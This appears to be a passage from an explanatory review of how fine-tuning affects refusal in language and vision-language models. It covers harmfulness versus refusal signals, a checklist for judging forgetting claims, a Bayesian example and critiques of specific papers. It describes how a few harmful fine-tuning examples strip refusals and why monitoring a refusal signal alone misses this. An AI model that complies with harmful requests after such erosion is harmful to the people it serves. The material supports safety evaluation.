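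Ordinary task tests don't measure refusal, because every question in a captioning or chart-reading test is harmless. The probability that a model answers a harmful request with "I cannot" could fall from 0.99 to 0.05 without changing its scores on these tests.

A safety test run at a temperature of 0 can miss a partial loss of refusal behavior. Suppose the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.60 on every harmful request. A refusal is still the most likely opening, so the harmful-compliance rate at a temperature of 0 stays at zero. At a temperature of 1, about 40% of answers begin differently, and many of those may go on to comply.

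### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

If refusal is only suppressed, a model might still separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally and answer both. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in their three chat models by comparing internal vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the end of the full prompt, just before the answer. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, the vectors at the end of the message mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests the model accepts.

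The researchers conclude that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. As a further check, they altered each signal while asking the models whether a request could cause harm. Altering the harmfulness signal could reverse their answer, while altering the refusal signal generally did not.

They then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separable inside the model after harmless fine-tuning, which is closer to an ordinary update. It attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply. That fits the general shift towards answering in the models trained on three text tasks.

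The evidence is suggestive but limited. Zhao and colleagues used three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one narrow kind of fine-tuning. The harmful requests that matter most are those the models accepted, and the harmfulness signal detected 93.9% of these in Llama-2 but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2.

Separability also doesn't prove that a model recognizes harm. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary and subject, and a model could represent those differences without using them to judge harm. Zhao and colleagues' experiment altering the signals partly answers this objection, but they ran it on the models as released. The findings therefore support only the claim that information separating many harmful requests from harmless ones can survive fine-tuning in text models. It is unknown whether the same holds for spoken requests or images, although VisionReasoner-7B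 showed a similar split between its reasoning and its answers in the grounding tests.

An internal measure of refusal can't replace a behavioural test, because the two can disagree in either direction. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models, the refusal signal stayed much the same while the models stopped refusing, so a developer who monitored only that signal would have missed the change.

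Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found further mismatches between models' behavior and their refusal direction, a pattern in the internal vectors associated with refusing. In Mistral, distillation preserved this direction better than replay did, yet the distilled model fulfilled far more harmful requests. The Llama model trained with replay largely kept refusing even when the researchers removed the direction, so it must have had other ways of refusing that the measure didn't capture.

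### Restoring a suppressed behaviour

Suppressed abilities are easier for a developer to recover than erased ones. A few examples, an instruction or a repair to the weights may be enough to restore a suppressed ability, but the developer has to teach the model an erased one again or go back to an earlier version.

Users get the model as released. If it fulfils 30% of harmful requests, it does so even if ten training examples would fix the problem. A forgetting score should therefore describe the released model, and papers should report any recovered score separately, along with what it took to recover the ability.

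After repairing a model, the developer has to measure both safety rates and the task scores again, because restoring refusal can make the model too cautious, as replay did with Mistral. The repair also may not last, since refusal that returns after ten examples could disappear as easily in the next round of training.

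## Judging a report of a low forgetting rate

A reader judging a low forgetting rate should first check the formula, because the rate can't be interpreted without it. Safety should come last, since most papers don't cover it.

### What to check, in order

1. Which formula produced the number, and which earlier score does it start from? Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught text models 1,000 facts. With their method, which updates only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score on other factual questions dropped by 11%. It dropped by 71% with LoRA and by 89% when they trained all the weights. These are shares of the starting score. The ordinary model seems to have started at about 14 out of 100, so its 89% is a loss of about 12 points.
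2. Which tasks and modalities do the tests cover, and in what order did the model learn the tasks? The tests should include every kind of input the model could handle before, typed text among them.
3. How much did the model learn? The paper should give the scores before training and right after each stage.
4. What happened to the worst task, and what happened after the worst stage? Only the full results table can answer this.
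5. How large is the uncertainty, both across test questions and, for a claim about a method, across training runs?
6. Did the developers measure the starting model's safety, both its harmful-compliance rate and its over-refusal rate? Lin and colleagues started from a model with pretraining only, so it probably had little refusal behaviour to lose.
7. Did they repeat the safety test after every stage, and in every modality the model accepts?

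A reader who cares only about safety can start with the sixth question. If the answer is no, good answers to the first five can't make up for it, and the reader has to ask the developer for a safety test or run one.

### From low forgetting to retained safety

Someone who reads "2% forgetting" and concludes that the model is still safe relies on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. The tests behind the 2% cover safety behaviour.
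2. The average hides no loss in it.
3. The sample could have shown a loss.
4. The test conditions match the way people will use the model.

The first premise is the easiest to check and fails most often. A reader only needs to see whether the tests include both harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. A benchmark with "safety" or "truthful" in its name may contain neither.

To support the second, the developer has to print the two safety rates separately, before and after training, for each set of requests.

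Supporting the third premise requires the number of requests and an interval for the change in each rate. Running the same test on a model known to have lost its refusals also helps. A developer can make one easily, since ten training examples were enough to stop Llama-2-7B-Chat from refusing. If that model passes too, the test can't detect the loss.

The developer should test the version that users will get, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, on every form of input and output it supports. Compressing the model after the test will change some of its answers.

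If any of the four premises fails, the 2% forgetting rate is no reason to think the model is safe, though the model hasn't necessarily become unsafe.

### How weak the evidence is

A low forgetting rate could still be indirect evidence of safety if models that retain their performance on earlier tasks also tend to keep refusing harmful requests. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models that have lost their safety behaviour also have a low forgetting rate.

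The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose 90% of models that kept their safety show low forgetting, and so do 70% of models that lost it. Suppose also that 95% of the first group pass a direct safety test, and 10% of the second. If p is the probability that a model kept its safety before the reader sees any result, the probability afterwards is

p · a/(p · a + (1 − p) · b)

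where a is the share of safe models with that result and b the share of unsafe ones.

| Result | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Low forgetting | 56% | 24% |
| Passed safety test | 90% | 70% |

A low forgetting rate is weak evidence that a model is safe, because it is nearly as common among the unsafe models as among the safe ones. The second column may be more accurate for an update whose training data contain no refusals.

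A high forgetting rate would be more informative than a low one. On the same figures, 10% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones have a high rate, so finding one lowers the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 25%.

The 70% figure is hypothetical but plausible, because the models that learned three text tasks in six different orders showed both low forgetting and increased harmful compliance in every order.

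A direct test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can be small. Suppose a test has 45 independent harmful requests, and a model passes only if it fulfils none of them. A model that fulfils 0.1% of such requests would pass 96% of the time, and one that fulfils 5% would pass 10% of the time. But this test wouldn't measure over-refusal or kinds of harm that its requests don't cover.

A low forgetting rate would be stronger evidence of safety if few unsafe models had one. If 20% of them did instead of 70%, a low rate would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 82%. To support a figure like 20%, researchers could measure forgetting and refusal in many models, across different tasks and training methods, and show that models that refuse less after fine-tuning usually do worse on their earlier tasks too. The results so far suggest otherwise. Adding more task benchmarks wouldn't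 help much, because a model that does well on one set of harmless questions will often do well on another, whether or not it still refuses harmful requests.

### A claim about vision-language models

When Zhu and colleagues trained only the self-attention projections of LLaVA-OneVision on five visual skills, the model lost 0.6 points on general benchmarks. A figure caption in the paper calls this "no forgetting".

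The researchers clearly define the 0.6 as the average change from the starting model on eight benchmarks after the last stage, averaged over three task orders. They report the loss on the five skills separately, as 2.3 points between each skill's own stage and the end of training. Weak learning explains little of the low forgetting, since the model gained over three quarters as much on the new skills with restricted training as it did when they trained the whole language model. The largest shortfall was in reading clocks, where accuracy in the default order reached 53% with restricted training and 72% with full training.

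Forgetting was also low on the worst benchmark and after the worst stage. In the default order, no benchmark ended more than 1 point below its starting score, and the average started at 76.4 and stayed at or above 76.3 after every stage.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the default order with two other models, and there the averages need more care:

| Model | Average change on eight benchmarks | Largest fall | Largest gain |
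|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.1 | −1.0 (documents, infographics) | +2.5 (real-world photographs) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −7.7 | −23.8 (documents) | +1.7 (SeedBench, a general test) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.6 | −1.7 (documents, infographics) | +9.2 (science questions) |

LLaVA-NeXT clearly forgot, losing a third of its score on document questions and 20 points on chart questions. That is still far better than training its whole language model, which lowered its score by 35.9 points on average.

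Qwen2.5-VL's average gain depends on one benchmark, the science questions. Six of the eight scores fell, and without the science questions the average change would be −0.6. The science score had already reached its final level after the first stage, in which the model learned to identify birds by giving the letter of an option. The model may have improved at answering in that format rather than at science.

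The counting task shows why a reader needs the scores for every stage. LLaVA-NeXT scored 60.5 right after learning to count, 9.9 two stages later after learning to read text in images, and 54.7 at the end. Backward transfer records a loss of only 5.8 points, but a developer who released the model one stage earlier would have released one that could hardly count. Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.4 both right after the counting stage and at the end, so its forgetting was zero. But it had started at 58.6, so training had already made it worse at counting by the end of that stage.

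The evidence on uncertainty is weaker. The researchers used significance tests to compare ways of training, but they give no confidence interval for the 0.6-point figure. They appear to have run each task order once, and they tested the two other models on only one order each. They also report that LLaVA-OneVision began to forget a little when they went on to train it on another large task, naming plant and animal species.

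None of the benchmarks contains harmful requests, so a low forgetting rate on them doesn't show that the model is still safe. The training also changed the language model, so its ability with text-only prompts may have changed, but the benchmarks only measure general ability with images.

The method might help with refusal. Across training steps and methods, the general scores fell as the model became more likely to produce number words in ordinary captions (a rank correlation of −0.84). Zhu and colleagues conclude that much of the forgetting is a shift in which words the model tends to produce. Refusal depends heavily on the opening words of an answer, so training that limits such shifts might protect it. This is a guess, but it could be tested by adding two columns to the results table.

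The claim holds up well for LLaVA-OneVision and these five skills. It is a reason to try the method on another model, but not to expect that model to lose only half a point.

### A claim about text models

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to learn from demonstrations, which are example answers written by an expert or another model. SDFT uses two versions of the same model, a student that receives only the question and a teacher that also receives a demonstration. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in that answer. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves as the student does.

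Shenfeld and colleagues claim in their abstract that one model can accumulate several skills "without performance regression", but later in the paper they acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the method as learning new skills without forgetting past capabilities.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills and measured forgetting as the change in its average score on six general benchmarks. The table shows the results for models trained on one skill each. The starting model averaged 65.5 on the six benchmarks and scored 74.3 on IFEval, the one that tests instruction following.

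| New skill | Score on new skill: start | Ordinary training | SDFT | Six-benchmark average: ordinary training | SDFT | Following instructions: ordinary training | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 | 35.3 | 66.8 |
| Use of software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 71.9 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 72.3 |

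Models trained with SDFT learned more than those given ordinary training on every skill, so SDFT's low forgetting doesn't come from weak learning. But the average doesn't show the worst result. After the chemistry training, the average fell by 1.0 point, while instruction following fell by 7.5. Gains of 3.1 points in programming and 2.0 in a common-sense test offset much of that drop. A developer whose product depends on exact instructions would care more about the drop in instruction following than about the average.

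The comparison with ordinary training may overstate SDFT's advantage. For each method, the researchers tried several settings and kept the model that scored best on the new skill. A model given ordinary training with milder settings might have scored slightly lower on the skill and forgotten much less, as happened with low learning rates in vision-language models.

The claim about accumulating skills rests on a separate experiment, in which one model learned all three skills in turn. The plot scales accuracy on each skill so that 0 is the starting model's accuracy and 1 is the best that either method reached. Equal drops on this scale can therefore represent very different losses in accuracy. If the best scores were those in the table, a drop of 0.1 would be about 4 points in chemistry and 1 point in medicine.

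Shenfeld and colleagues generally used three seeds and report 95% intervals across them. This is more than most papers report, but the table of benchmark scores has no intervals. Their results also depend on the model. With a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, SDFT learned the chemistry task less well than ordinary training did. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a guide for developers, warns that the method will probably work poorly on newer Qwen models that reason at length, unless the developer regenerates the demonstrations for them.

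Results for a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), are a reason for caution about longer sequences. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. That test involved training on one programming task and measuring forgetting on three other benchmarks. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues used SDPO for continual training in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), it led to more forgetting than GRPO and training sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to a loop in which teacher and student reinforce each other's errors. SDFT is a different method, and its slowly changing teacher is meant to prevent such instability. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training became unstable when they used the current student as its own teacher.

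The paper has no more evidence on safety than the one on vision-language models. Its six benchmarks cover common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, but none tests refusal. The starting model this time was a chat model, so it had refusal behaviour that it could have lost during fine-tuning.

Two details of the method could affect refusal in opposite directions. Because the teacher follows the student, it gradually loses any refusal the student loses. The student also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, which the researchers stopped by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the training loss. Refusal seems to depend most on these tokens, so leaving them out might reduce the damage to refusal, although changes to the shared weights could still alter them. Only a test with harmful and harmless requests,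 before training and after each skill, would show which effect is larger.
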